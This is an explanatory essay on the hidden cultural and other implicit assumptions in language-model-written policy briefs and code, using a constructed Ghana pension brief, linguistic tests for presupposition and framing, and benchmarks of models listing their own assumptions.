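# Hidden cultural and other implicit assumptions in language-model text, and the limits of listing assumptions

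## What a hidden assumption is, and what an assumptions list is for

Governments, charities and consultancies use language models to draft policy analysis, and they often ask the model to finish with a list of its assumptions. A typical list includes a growth rate, an inflation rate and a population projection. Each entry is a *declared assumption*, meaning one stated openly as an assumption, and the whole set is the *assumptions list* (also called an assumption inventory). A reader who doubts an entry can see which part of the analysis depends on it.

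A brief on pensions also depends on some idea of who counts as a household, which institutions will carry out the plan and what a good old age looks like. If the prompt doesn't specify these things, the model fills them in while writing, usually without stating them in the text. These *implicit assumptions* matter most to readers whose country or family differs from the one the text describes.

### A definition from software

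The most exact definition comes from programming, where a vague request and its result are easy to compare. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, defines an implicit assumption of a prompt and the code written from it as a proposition that meets three conditions:

- the prompt does not state it;
- the code behaves as if it were true;
- at least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt, yet would give meaningfully different code.

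Here, two versions are "meaningfully different" only if they behave differently on at least one input that the prompt does not rule out.

One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks credentials and returns a session token. A typical model-written answer stores passwords with MD5 (an old and weak method of scrambling them), issues tokens that never expire and keeps all sessions in temporary memory, though the request mentioned none of these. Short code can also contain hidden assumptions. When asked to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target, a model wrote seven lines that return the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers, stop at the first matching pair, and return an empty list if there is no match. Wu calls the resulting defects "working-but-wrong" because such code can pass its tests and still do something the developer never wanted. All 180 tasks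 in Wu's benchmark contained at least two such assumptions.

Anyone can see the name MD5 in the code. It is hidden only in the sense that the developer isn't told that the model chose it and could have chosen something else.

Nobody can run a policy brief on test inputs, so the definition needs restating for prose. An implicit assumption is something the text relies on but the prompt does not state, and for which a reasonable alternative would have changed the text in a way that a decision-maker would notice, such as a different recommendation, group of beneficiaries or body in charge. Somebody has to judge which alternatives are reasonable, which the software version mostly avoids, and a reviewer in Accra may decide differently from one in Stockholm. The definition picks out choices that nobody has had the chance to examine, and some of them will be correct.

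### The Ghana brief

The following example is constructed, figures included. Suppose the prompt is: "Write a short brief on how Ghana should improve support for people in old age, and list your assumptions." The answer:

> Ghana should close the old-age income gap by expanding its contributory pension scheme. Employers would deduct a further 2 per cent from each worker's monthly pay and send it to the national pension fund, which would pay benefits from age 60. The typical household, two parents and their children, would give up little income today. In return, parents could retire without becoming a burden on their children. A pension worth half of final salary would let most retired people live independently in their own homes. Where contributions fall short, the government would top up the pension from general taxation. Labour inspectors would visit employers from the first year, and the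 scheme should reach full coverage within ten years.
>
> Assumptions:
> 1. Real GDP grows by 5 per cent a year.
> 2. Prices rise by an average of 8 per cent a year.
> 3. The number of people aged 60 and over follows the official projection.
> 4. Social protection keeps its present share of government spending.
> 5. Nine in ten employers pay contributions in full and on time.

The list looks responsible, and an economist could argue with every line. The brief also relies on at least five assumptions the list leaves out.

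| Implicit assumption | Where the brief relies on it | An alternative that also fits the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Most workers are on a payroll | "deduct a further 2 per cent from each worker's monthly pay" | Support that does not pass through an employer |
| The household is a couple and their children | "The typical household, two parents and their children" | Several generations or adult siblings who pool income |
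| The goal is to live independently | "keep a home of their own" | A secure and respected place in a relative's home |
| The instrument is contributory insurance | "expanding its contributory pension scheme" | A tax-funded pension for everyone above a set age, or payments to carers |
| The state is the provider | "the national pension fund" | Families, congregations or savings groups, with public money behind them |

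Payroll employment is the easiest of these assumptions to check against figures. According to the Ghana Statistical Service's *Quarterly Labour Force Survey (QLFS) Report* for the first three quarters of 2025, more than two-thirds of employed people were in vulnerable employment, which usually means working for themselves without employees or helping unpaid in a family business. The survey counted about 13.5 million employed people, so more than nine million were in this category, and most of them had no employer who could deduct anything.

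Figures for informal employment, which also includes wage workers whose jobs lack formal protection, support the same conclusion, though they differ. Oppong (2025), in *Ghana’s informal sector holds 80% of jobs; contributes just 27% to GDP*, reported the statistical service's estimate of nearly 80 per cent of the workforce. In July 2025 the head of the service, Alhassan Iddrisu, said "over 70%", according to GhanaWeb's *Ghana's unemployment rate still pegged at 14.7%* (2025). Either figure is a problem for the brief, because the scheme would fall far short of full coverage even if labour inspectors visited every employer in the country.

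If growth turns out to be 3 per cent instead of the declared 5, pensions are smaller or the government's top-up is larger, and somebody adjusts a number. If the hidden payroll assumption is wrong and most workers have no employer, the plan has no way to collect its money. The compliance entry also depends on the payroll assumption, because the rate at which employers pay helps a reader judge national coverage only if most workers have employers.

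The other four implicit assumptions are harder to settle with a statistic, and independent living cannot be settled that way at all, because it is a view about what old age should be like. Rejecting one assumption also does not mean rejecting the others. A tax-funded pension, for example, would remove the need for a payroll, but the state would still be the provider, and the assumptions of a small household and a separate home would be unaffected.

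### Some neighbouring terms

A *presupposition* is something a sentence treats as already accepted, and still conveys when someone negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Ghana should close the old-age income gap", "Ghana should not close the old-age income gap" and "Should Ghana close the old-age income gap?" all convey that the gap exists. Questions given to analysts can also contain presuppositions. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a US military intelligence manual, gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly stated question about weapons of mass destruction (WMD). An analyst can work on it for months without asking whether the weapons exist.

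*Framing*, a broader term, means selecting and stressing some aspects of a matter so that one account of the problem and its remedy seems natural. The brief opens by describing old age as an "income gap", which makes a pension seem the obvious thing to offer. If it had opened with frail people whose children have moved to the city, which could also be accurate, care would have seemed the obvious choice.

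A *cultural default* is the set of values, customs or point of view that a model supplies when the prompt names no culture. A *jurisdictional default* is the country or legal system it supplies when the prompt names none. The Ghana prompt names a country, which should prevent a jurisdictional default. It doesn't specify whether older people should live with their relatives, but the brief includes an answer anyway.

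An *underspecified prompt* leaves out something the right answer depends on. Nearly every policy request is underspecified in this sense, because the person asking also takes some things for granted. In the Ghana prompt, "support" could mean money, care or company.

### Why a model fills the gaps

Language models learn in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. When a prompt leaves something unspecified, the most likely continuation is whatever usually appears in similar documents. If most documents about pension reform discuss wages and contributions, the answer will too. In post-training, developers train the model further on how to respond to users. If the people or programs grading its answers score a finished brief higher than a question about what the user meant, the model learns to write the brief without asking. The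 model's default assumptions therefore depend on which documents it learned from and who or what graded its answers.

Wu cites some evidence of this tendency to carry on from HumanEvalComm, which tests whether models ask for clarification when a programming request is ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. They usually went ahead and wrote code. Wu argues that the problem is worse than it was with human programmers because models skip the steps at which somebody could notice an ambiguity. A traditional software project moves from requirements to design and then to code, while a model goes from request to code in one step. Policy work has similar stages, such as terms of reference, scoping meetings and outlines that colleagues argue over, and a model skips them all when it writes a brief from one sentence.

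### Where assumptions lists come from

Listing assumptions is a much older practice than prompting, and intelligence agencies have turned it into a formal procedure. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of techniques for analysts, begins with what it calls the "mind-set" challenge: analysts must judge complex foreign events from incomplete and ambiguous information, with the ordinary limits of the human mind. One of its techniques is the Key Assumptions Check. The online summary *Key Assumptions Check* describes a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and that forms the basis of their assessment, often without their being aware of it. The check has four steps:

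1. Write down the current line of analysis where everyone involved can see it.
2. Spell out all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for that line to hold.
3. Challenge each premise. Why must it be true, and is it true under all conditions?
4. Cut the list to those that really must be true, and consider what information would overturn them.

Listing assumptions helps analysts most at the start of a project, though they can also do it before they finalise a judgement or when a group has worked on one subject long enough to stop questioning itself. The summary's example is the search for the Washington sniper in 2002. Investigators assumed he was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. This idea looks much less solid when each part is examined separately. It was highly likely but not certain that the sniper was male and that he was acting alone, and only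 possible that he had military training. A credible eyewitness account supported the white van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the Washington suburbs. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. The example applies the procedure in hindsight, so it explains the procedure well but is no evidence that using it would have caught him sooner.

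*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence for American intelligence agencies, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges an important gap in the information, and should explain what follows for the judgement if it proves wrong. The rule therefore calls for the important assumptions rather than a complete list. By that standard, payroll employment belongs at the top of the Ghana list, well above inflation.

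The rule works only if the author knows which assumptions the text depends on most. The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) offers some help. Red teaming is the practice of having people challenge a plan before anyone relies on it. In the handbook's "assumptions check", the reviewer marks the explicit assumptions in a text and then looks for unstated ones, using phrases such as "typically", "generally" and "experience has shown" as signs. The reviewer then asks how valid each assumption is and what happens if it is invalid. In the Ghana brief, looking for these phrases leads the reviewer to "the typical household" and to nothing else in the table. A longer version, the "assumptions review", adds questions about the evidence for each assumption and whether it may have been true only in the past.

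These techniques are popular, but it is less clear how well they work. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that agencies greatly increased their use of such techniques after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons, but made little effort to find out whether analysis improved. The few experiments they could cite gave mixed results, and none tested the assumptions check. In their own small pilot study, publications that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the rest. This is mildly encouraging, although the analysts who chose the techniques may have been more careful to begin with. Artner and colleagues also warned that the techniques are unlikely to help once analysts use them only to check boxes.

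A user can now ask a language model for an assumptions list in one sentence. Stoica and colleagues, whom Wu cites, describe two simple ways for a model to handle an ambiguous request. It can ask the user what they meant, or it can answer and state the assumptions behind the answer. The second requires no extra work from the user at the start, which probably explains much of its appeal. Some analysts instead use models to find assumptions in finished documents. Scott Roberts had GPT-4 check a published report on North Korean IT workers, one chunk of text at a time, and got about 30 assumptions, of "varying quality" according to the *Key Assumptions Check* summary. GPT-4 often flagged a claim as an assumption when the report supported it with evidence in another chunk.

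Intelligence analysts who run a Key Assumptions Check start from a written conclusion and ask what would have to be true for it to hold. Asking this about the Ghana brief leads fairly quickly to "workers must have employers". But a model told to "list your assumptions" can comply without asking that question, by appending five entries that would suit a pension brief for almost any country.

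## Reading a policy text for what it takes for granted

A reader can find many of the assumptions missing from the Ghana list without asking the model, by going through the brief sentence by sentence and asking what must be assumed for each one to make sense. Doing this first makes it easier to judge what a model or a colleague later reports about the text.

The table gives eight places to look, each with an invented sentence.

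| Where the assumption sits | Sentence | Assumption | Rival assumption | Why an ordinary list would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "Farmers do not realise that improved seed pays for itself." | The seed pays for itself | It pays only in years of good rain | The sentence is about what farmers know, so the seed looks settled |
| Implicature | "Widows without sons will receive a home visit." | Sons look after their mothers | Daughters do, or nobody does | There is no statement about sons to copy into the list |
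| Statement of the problem | "To reduce truancy, the city will hire attendance officers." | Pupils stay away because nobody makes them come | The school bus is unreliable | The problem looks like the topic |
| Categories and units of count | "Each household will receive one water meter." | A household is one family with its own tap | Several families share a yard and a tap | "Household" looks like a neutral statistical term |
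| Measure of success | "The clinic will cut the average visit to ten minutes." | Shorter visits are better | Patients need time to explain what is wrong | Authors list forecasts and forget that a target is also a choice |
| Options never mentioned | "The city can widen the road or build a bypass." | Traffic needs more road | Buses or charges could reduce traffic | There are no words on the page to mark |
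| Who acts and who is acted on | "Refugees will be placed in suitable work." | Officials decide what is suitable | Refugees find work themselves once they have permits | The verb leaves out whoever decides |
| Metaphor | "The plan will stem the flood of migrants to the capital." | Migration is a danger | The capital needs the workers | It looks like a matter of style |

These places overlap. In the Ghana brief, for example, "burden" is a metaphor that also implies a moral judgement. It doesn't matter much which row a finding goes under.

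### Presuppositions and their triggers

Linguists call the words and constructions that signal a presupposition *triggers*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists ten classes of them and describes these as a small sample. A few turn up constantly in policy writing:

- **Definite descriptions.** "The skills shortage in the north" conveys that there is one.
- **Verbs of starting, stopping and continuing.** "The district has stopped charging school fees" conveys that it used to charge them.
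- **"Again".** "The reform will make farming profitable again" conveys that farming was once profitable.
- **"Still".** "Villagers still cook with wood" conveys that they did so before, and usually hints that they should have moved on by now.
- **"Fail to".** "Parents fail to register births" conveys that somebody expected them to.
- **"Realise", "know" and "regret".** Whatever follows the verb normally comes across as true.

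The sentence about school fees shows how the negation test works. It conveys that the district used to charge fees and no longer does. "The district has not stopped charging school fees" still conveys that the district used to charge them, so that is what the original sentence presupposes. The presupposition also remains when the sentence becomes a question or part of a conditional, as in "If the district has stopped charging school fees, enrolment should rise."

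The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several of these tests, because negation is awkward with some triggers. "The ministry didn't consult farmers, too" is hard to interpret, but "if the ministry consulted farmers, too" clearly conveys that it consulted someone besides farmers. An author can cancel a presupposition by denying it: "The district has not stopped charging fees, because it never charged any."

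Readers can use a list of triggers to decide where to look, but the tests matter more. *Measuring Bias and Agreement in Large Language Model Presupposition Judgments* (Atwell, Simons and Alikhani, 2025) describes a collection of 1,200 passages for which ordinary readers judged how sure the speaker was of a clause such as "that the seed pays". Some verbs that linguists don't class as triggers made the clause seem taken for granted more often than the trigger "know" did.

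Most presuppositions are harmless. For example, the phrase "expanding its contributory pension scheme" presupposes that Ghana has such a scheme, which it does. A presupposition is an implicit assumption only if a reasonable alternative to it would have changed the text, so the reader can expect to cross out most of the presuppositions found with the tests.

### Why readers let presuppositions through

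*Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) treats presupposing as something speakers do. A speaker who presupposes something treats it as part of the *common ground*, which is what everyone in the conversation accepts for its purposes, believes that everyone accepts, and so on. Suppose Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know she had a sister, but he adds this to the common ground without comment, since Alice must know whether she has one. This is called *accommodation*. If Bob answers that the sister could take a bus, he rejects Alice's excuse but still accepts that she has a sister. Similarly, a reader who objects that 2 per cent is too much to deduct from monthly pay has accepted that there is monthly pay to deduct it from.

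Bob's reaction is reasonable because Alice is an authority on her own family. The author of a policy brief usually has no such authority over the things the brief takes for granted. Stalnaker also borrows an example in which a daughter tells her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week, when he didn't know she was engaged. He would surely want to talk about the engagement before the move. The two examples suggest three questions to ask about each presupposition:

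1. Who would have to accept this already for the sentence to pass without comment? A minister, a market trader and a village widow may differ.
2. Does the author have a special reason to know it, as Alice knows about her sister?
3. Would some reader want to discuss it first, as the father would?

If the answer to the second question is no, or the answer to the third is yes, the author should either state the point and support it or add it to the assumptions list. Nobody has to believe a declared assumption. Stalnaker distinguishes accepting a proposition from believing it, and people often accept a doubtful one in order to plan. This is harmless as long as everyone knows they are doing it.

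There is some evidence that readers examine presupposed content less closely than content stated openly. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) cites a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge implied claims, such as that the Left would open the borders, but the same claims met immediate resistance when pilot versions stated them openly.

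Text from language models can contain many loaded presuppositions. Garassino, Brocca and Masia (2025), in *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts*, compared eight speeches by French and Italian politicians with eight that ChatGPT-4 wrote in the politicians' names. They counted presuppositions that carried an attack, praise or an opinion, and found more of them per thousand words in the model's speeches. The model often used verbs such as "defend", "protect" and "strengthen" in stock phrases. A promise to "defend our values" takes for granted that the audience shares some values and that something threatens those values.

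The sample was small, and a prompt for a rally speech invites this kind of language. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. About 41 per cent of the premises in its collection of reconstructed arguments were implicit, but arguments written by models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5 series, had fewer implicit premises than those written by people. Both results can be right, because a brief can set out its reasoning step by step and still use loaded wording that favours one answer.

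### Implicature

An *implicature* is something a reader infers from the author's choice of what to write, although the sentence doesn't strictly commit the author to it. For example, an author who limits home visits to widows without sons, as in the first table, presumably thinks that widows with sons have someone to look after them.

The test for an implicature is to add a denial of it and see whether the result makes sense. "Widows without sons will receive a home visit, and so will widows with sons" is clumsy but consistent. Denying a presupposition in a plain statement produces a contradiction, as in "The district has stopped charging fees, though it never charged any." Because an author can always deny having meant an implicature, it is harder to establish than a presupposition. A reader can find implicatures by looking for details that seem narrower than the sentence requires and asking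 what belief would make them worth including.

### What counts as the problem

Someone could test every sentence in a brief and still miss that the whole brief is about the wrong problem. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, offers a way to examine a text as a whole. A frame, in his account, can do four things:

- define a problem;
- diagnose its causes;
- make a moral judgement;
- suggest a remedy.

A single sentence may perform several of these four functions, many sentences perform none, and a frame need not include all four. To use the list, a reader copies out the words that perform each function, notes any function the text leaves out, and then fills in the four functions again for a rival frame.

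In the Ghana brief, the problem is an income gap, the moral judgement is that parents should not become a burden on their children, and the remedy is a larger contributory pension. The brief gives no cause for the gap. The remedy makes most sense if older people could have saved when they were younger but didn't. If they earned little all their lives, a pension that depends on their contributions will be small too.

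Entman gives as much weight to what a frame leaves out as to what it includes. In the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, he writes, the news presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. It rarely presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, because political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for it. A reader who only compared the two remedies would not have noticed the omission. When a brief presents options, it therefore helps to write down two or three that it doesn't mention and ask why they are absent.

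The choice of measure can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent of participants chose it over a gamble, but 22 per cent did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. Likewise, a pension brief can look very different depending on whether it reports how many people have joined the scheme or how many have not. Entman adds that finding a frame in a text doesn't prove that it influences readers, since they bring ideas of their own.

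In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (2012), the political theorist Carol Bacchi starts from the idea that what people propose to do about something reveals what they think needs to change. If a ministry offers training to improve women's chances of promotion, it implies that women's lack of training is holding them back. Bacchi then asks six questions, shortened here. Only the first answer is Bacchi's, and the rest are illustrations.

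1. **What problem does the proposal imply?** Women lack training.
2. **What assumptions lie behind this view of the problem?** Promotion goes to the people with the best skills.
3. **How did this view come about?** Perhaps the ministry has a training department and nobody responsible for promotion panels.
4. **What does it leave unquestioned, and could someone think about the problem differently?** It leaves out the panels themselves and the hours that senior staff have to work.
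5. **What effects does it have?** A trained woman whom the panel passes over may blame herself.
6. **Where do people produce and defend this view, and how could others challenge it?** Training providers may defend it. Promotion figures for equally trained men and women could challenge it.

Bacchi then asks analysts to apply the same questions to their own proposals. Later slides by Bacchi (2021) list this as a seventh step. An analyst can answer the first, second and fourth questions from the text in an afternoon. Answering the others usually requires history, interviews or data.

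Bacchi describes the approach as open-ended rather than a formula. She lengthened its name from "What's the Problem?" because some readers thought the aim was to discover the real problem. The same questions therefore apply to any rival account of the problem. A brief that treats old age in Ghana as a matter of family care may assume that relatives have time to provide it and that daughters will do so unpaid.

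The method also works on government instruments such as censuses, where it can reveal assumptions in the categories and units of count. A census that records one head for each household depends on earlier decisions about who counts as a member and who speaks for the others. An analyst who uses the figures accepts these decisions, often without noticing them.

A reader can find out who acts by turning nouns back into verbs. Garassino and colleagues point out that a noun made from a verb, as in "the continuation of" a policy, lets the writer leave out who is continuing it. To turn "expansion of coverage" back into a verb, the reader has to ask who enrols whom. In the Ghana brief, employers deduct, the fund pays, the government tops up and inspectors visit. Families give up income and parents retire, but none of the intended beneficiaries gets to choose anything.

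Metaphors are easiest to judge when restated literally. "Becoming a burden on their children" might be rewritten as "eating at their children's table and sleeping in their house". Some readers would still see a problem, while others would see an ordinary family.

### The Ghana brief, phrase by phrase

The table returns to the assumptions already found in the Ghana brief, adds several more and gives what would change in the recommendation.

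| Phrase | Assumption | Alternative | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the old-age income gap" | The main problem is lack of money | The main problem is lack of care or company | Some of the money would go to carers and day centres |
| "each worker's monthly pay" | Income arrives as a regular wage | Income arrives with the harvest or the day's sales | People could pay in irregular amounts, or the scheme would not depend on contributions |
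| "The typical household, two parents and their children" | The costs fall on a couple and their children | Several generations share a budget | The estimate would cover everyone who shares the money |
| "parents could retire" | People stop work at a definite point | They work a little less each year | A partial pension could start earlier |
| "becoming a burden on their children" | Support from children is a cost to avoid | It is a fair return for earlier care | The government would help families who support a parent |
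| "half of final salary" | Benefits should follow past earnings | Everyone needs a similar minimum | A flat pension would do more for people who did unpaid work |
| "live independently in their own homes" | A separate home is the goal | The goal is a secure place with relatives | Grants could pay for an extra room in a family house |
| "Labour inspectors would visit employers" | Employers who evade the rules are the main obstacle | Most workers have no employer | Enrolment would go through markets, co-operatives or mobile phones |
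| "full coverage within ten years" | Success means that people have joined | Success means that they can afford food and medicine | The target would concern what the pension can buy |
| No phrase | A contributory scheme is the only serious option | A tax-funded pension could reach everyone | The brief would compare the two on cost and reach |

Survey figures already support the alternative about employers, but several of the others are guesses about how people in Ghana live. A reader who, without checking, replaces the small household with a large and affectionate extended family has swapped one cultural assumption for another. The writer of a real brief would check each guess against household data or ask older people in Ghana.

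### How readings go wrong

People who have just learned to look for hidden assumptions can easily read too much into a text. Pastor and Oostdijk, following the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues, warn that an analyst who supplies somebody's unstated premises may attack a straw man. An analyst can also complete any argument by adding the premise "if the stated reasons are true, the conclusion follows", so being able to fill a gap shows very little about what the writer assumed.

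Their own annotators worked under tighter rules. They had to identify a familiar pattern of argument, such as reasoning from a moral judgement, and then write the missing premise so that the conclusion followed. Policy readers can use the same check. The line about burdens supports a pension only if it is bad for parents to depend on their children, so that premise belongs among the findings. The argument doesn't need the premise that Ghanaian children resent their parents, so adding it would be over-reading.

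Careful readers also disagree. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa or alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Values above about 0.6 generally count as reasonably reliable.

Annotators agree closely on wording and less on what the wording is for. Garassino and colleagues first decided together which presuppositions to include. They then agreed closely on the type of trigger (kappa from 0.82 to 0.97) and much less on whether it served to criticise, praise or take a stance (0.43 to 0.78). In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), 51 people sorted 30 prompts into three classes of implicature, and their agreement was only 0.41, although the researchers had written the prompts to fit the classes. Pastor and Oostdijk's annotators had an agreement of 0.52 on whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion.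 Pastor and Oostdijk also discuss an older dataset in which annotators wrote out missing premises in their own words, and only 32 per cent of the words overlapped. Two people can express the same premise differently, so this figure probably exaggerates the disagreement.

Broad frames are easier to agree on. *How Diplomacy Reshapes Online Discourse* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.75 for people sorting 500 Reddit posts into five frames, including threat and diplomacy. In *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (2026), agreement between annotators looking for time-related frames reached 0.68 on whole English articles and 0.80 on German ones. They agreed less about individual sentences, so readers may agree that a frame is present but mark different sentences.

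Discussion greatly improves agreement between readers, though part of the gain can come from narrowing the task. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers looked for seven frames in 100 American news articles about mpox. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.57 in the first round to 0.84 in the second, after they had compared their readings. But to improve reliability, they also looked for explicit signs of each frame and avoided relying on inferred connotations. That is sensible for counting frames in thousands of articles, but someone reviewing a policy brief needs the connotations they set aside.

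Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored 0.63 against that study's final labels, slightly higher than the two people's initial agreement with each other. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52, and the open models tended to find frames that weren't there. Claude scored 0.95 on a frame about racial disparities but only 0.42 on one about preparing for epidemics, where the two people had also disagreed at first. In the Reddit study, a model scored 0.79 on the five broad frames against the labels people had agreed on. *PolicyLLM* (2026), which tested models on American and Chinese policy questions, found that they sometimes misread a policy's intent or its institutional logic. One model picked out "supply-side structural reform" as the main ideological signal in a policy on financial leasing, even though the policy explicitly referred to the Belt and Road Initiative.

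The results on presuppositions are weaker. Atwell and colleagues compared six open models with human judgements, and on naturally occurring sentences the best model scored 0.52 out of a perfect 1. On a second set, agreement was generally lower for newspaper text than for fiction or conversation, and lower when the subject of the sentence was a woman. They advise checking results from models used this way by hand. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 120 people and found that some models matched people's judgements more closely than others.

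Most of these models are weaker than the ones analysts have now, so the scores probably understate what a current model can do. A better model will not remove all the disagreement, because sometimes there is no single human answer to match. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found moderate agreement between models and people. The people disagreed most at the most subjective steps, such as deciding whether a text gives enough support for an inference.

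High agreement between readers can also mislead. Kunjar and colleagues mention the risk of "coder frames", in which readers find in a text the ideas they brought to it. Two economists on monthly salaries could read the Ghana brief separately, produce identical notes and both miss the payroll assumption, because it is true of everyone they work with. It helps if one of the readers has a different kind of job or household, and if both write their notes before they talk.

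They should also keep the items they can't agree on. Garassino and colleagues discarded disputed cases, which makes sense when the aim is a clean count. Pastor and Oostdijk kept the differing labels, partly because some disagreement reflects differences in how people interpret a text. If one reader marks "burden" and the other sees nothing odd about it, the brief's intended readers may well be divided too.

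## Asking the model for its assumptions, and how much it leaves out

A language model can search a brief for assumptions in seconds, so it is useful alongside human readers. The assumptions it finds depend a good deal on how the user asks.

### Ways to ask

The simplest approach is to ask the model for its assumptions in the original prompt, as with "list your assumptions" in the Ghana prompt. The resulting list can be too generic to be much use, as it was in that brief.

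Alternatively, the user can go back to the finished text in a second pass. They give a model both the original prompt and the answer, and ask for every choice in the answer that the prompt did not require. Wu's tool does this with a two-phase prompt. In the first phase, the model reasons about the choices and names at least one realistic alternative to each. In the second, it turns them into records with a description, a rationale, the alternatives, a category, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a severity rating. A version for policy work could read:

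> Below are a request and the brief that answers it. First, list every choice in the brief that the request did not require. For each one, quote the words that rely on it, name at least one realistic alternative, and explain how that alternative would change the recommendation. Then list any options and groups of people that the brief leaves out.

For the Ghana brief, one of the records might look like this (a constructed example):

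- Words in the brief: "the government would top up the pension from general taxation"
- Assumption: taxpayers outside the scheme should help to pay for the pensions of its members
- Alternative: contributions rise or pensions fall until the fund balances
- What would change: a market trader with no pension would no longer subsidise an office worker's

The user can also specify what the model must report by giving it fixed fields to fill in. *HiddenLens* (Singh, Suman and Patidar, 2026) does this for software requirements written in ordinary English, such as "The system shall process user requests quickly". Its prompt has four fields: the ambiguous term, the assumption behind it, the risk if the assumption is wrong, and a question for the analyst. For "quickly", the assumption might be a response within 200 milliseconds with 1,000 people using the system at once.

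Their system looks for ambiguous terms first, and returns the requirement unchanged if it finds none. That would be a problem in policy work, because an assumption can depend on clear wording, as the payroll assumption in the Ghana brief depends on "each worker's monthly pay". It would work better to give the model a field for each subject: how people earn, who belongs to a household, who pays, who delivers the service and what counts as success. The model then has to write something about households even if it would have left them off an open list. It may also invent an entry, so the prompt should allow the answer "the brief does not settle this". The fields will still miss assumptions about subjects their author didn't think of.

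### Precision, recall and F1

To measure how complete a list is, researchers compare it with a reference list of assumptions for the same text. *Precision* is the share of the model's items that match the reference list. *Recall* is the share of the reference items that the model found. *F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference list contains the five implicit assumptions first identified in the Ghana brief, and a model returns four items, three of which match. Its precision is 3/4 = 0.75, its recall is 3/5 = 0.6, and its F1 is 0.67. A model that returned a single correct item would have perfect precision but a recall of only 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. Recall usually matters more to a reviewer because, as Wu points out, a missed assumption is worse than a spurious one that a reader can quickly reject.

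Wu's benchmark has 180 short Python tasks, 150 from two public collections and 30 new. The reference lists contain 676 assumptions, or 3.8 per task on average. Wu scored each method in two ways. The lenient score only requires an item to be in the same category as a reference item (the six categories include error handling and security). The strict score also requires the two to describe the same decision.

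| Method | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the comments in the code | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek and Qwen-32B combined | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.806 |

In a policy example, the lenient rule could count an item about how relatives share money as finding the assumption that a household is a couple and their children, because both concern families. A reviewer needs the actual assumption, so the combined models' strict score of 0.662 is more relevant than their lenient score of 0.816. Even the strict score is approximate, because a program decided whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and it agreed with human judgement on 24 of the 30 pairs that Wu used to set its threshold.

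GPT-4o's scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-4o also wrote the reference lists, using the same prompt.

In a preliminary test on the 30 new tasks, Wu compared ways of asking the model for its assumptions. A plain request for a list reached an F1 of 0.41, a request to reason step by step first reached 0.56, and the two-phase prompt reached 0.59. Most of the gain therefore came from making the model reason before it wrote the list, and with so few tasks the last 0.03 could be chance. Asking the model what it would want to clarify before coding did worst, at 0.37, because its questions were about what might matter rather than what the code did.

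Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern in their requirements. A bare request to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had a recall of 0.61. Their full system, which adds the search for ambiguous terms, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, reached 0.78. It is unclear what these figures measure, because the paper describes its reference list both as written by human annotators and as generated by a program that sent each requirement to a language model. If a model wrote the list, the scores partly measure how well two models agree.

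In Wu's study, models tended to miss assumptions that had no obvious sign in the code. For example, one program kept its users in temporary memory by starting with an empty list of them, and nothing in its wording mentioned storage. Models also reported things that weren't there, such as login tokens that expire after an hour in code that set no expiry. Wu suggests requiring evidence from the code before a model may report a security assumption, and the policy prompt above asks for a quotation for the same reason. But a quotation rule would also exclude the assumption that a contributory scheme is the only serious option for Ghana, because there are no words to quote for it, so the prompt asks about omissions separately.

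### How far the coding results apply to policy

The programs in the benchmark average about 11 lines, and six categories cover all their assumptions. Two developers who sorted a sample into these categories agreed closely (kappa 0.85). Policy analysis has no such agreed set of categories, and readers of ordinary prose agree much less about what a text implies.

Programmers also know most of the alternatives already. Anyone who has written a search function knows that it could return either a number or its position. Someone who has only known old people to live in separate homes is less familiar with the alternatives, and this applies to the people who compile reference lists as well as to models.

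The models in Wu's study are also well behind current models, which would probably score higher on the same tasks, but higher scores would not show how they perform on a ten-page brief. The finding most likely to apply more widely is that reasoning about a finished text produces a better list than a plain request, since this held for both code and written requirements.

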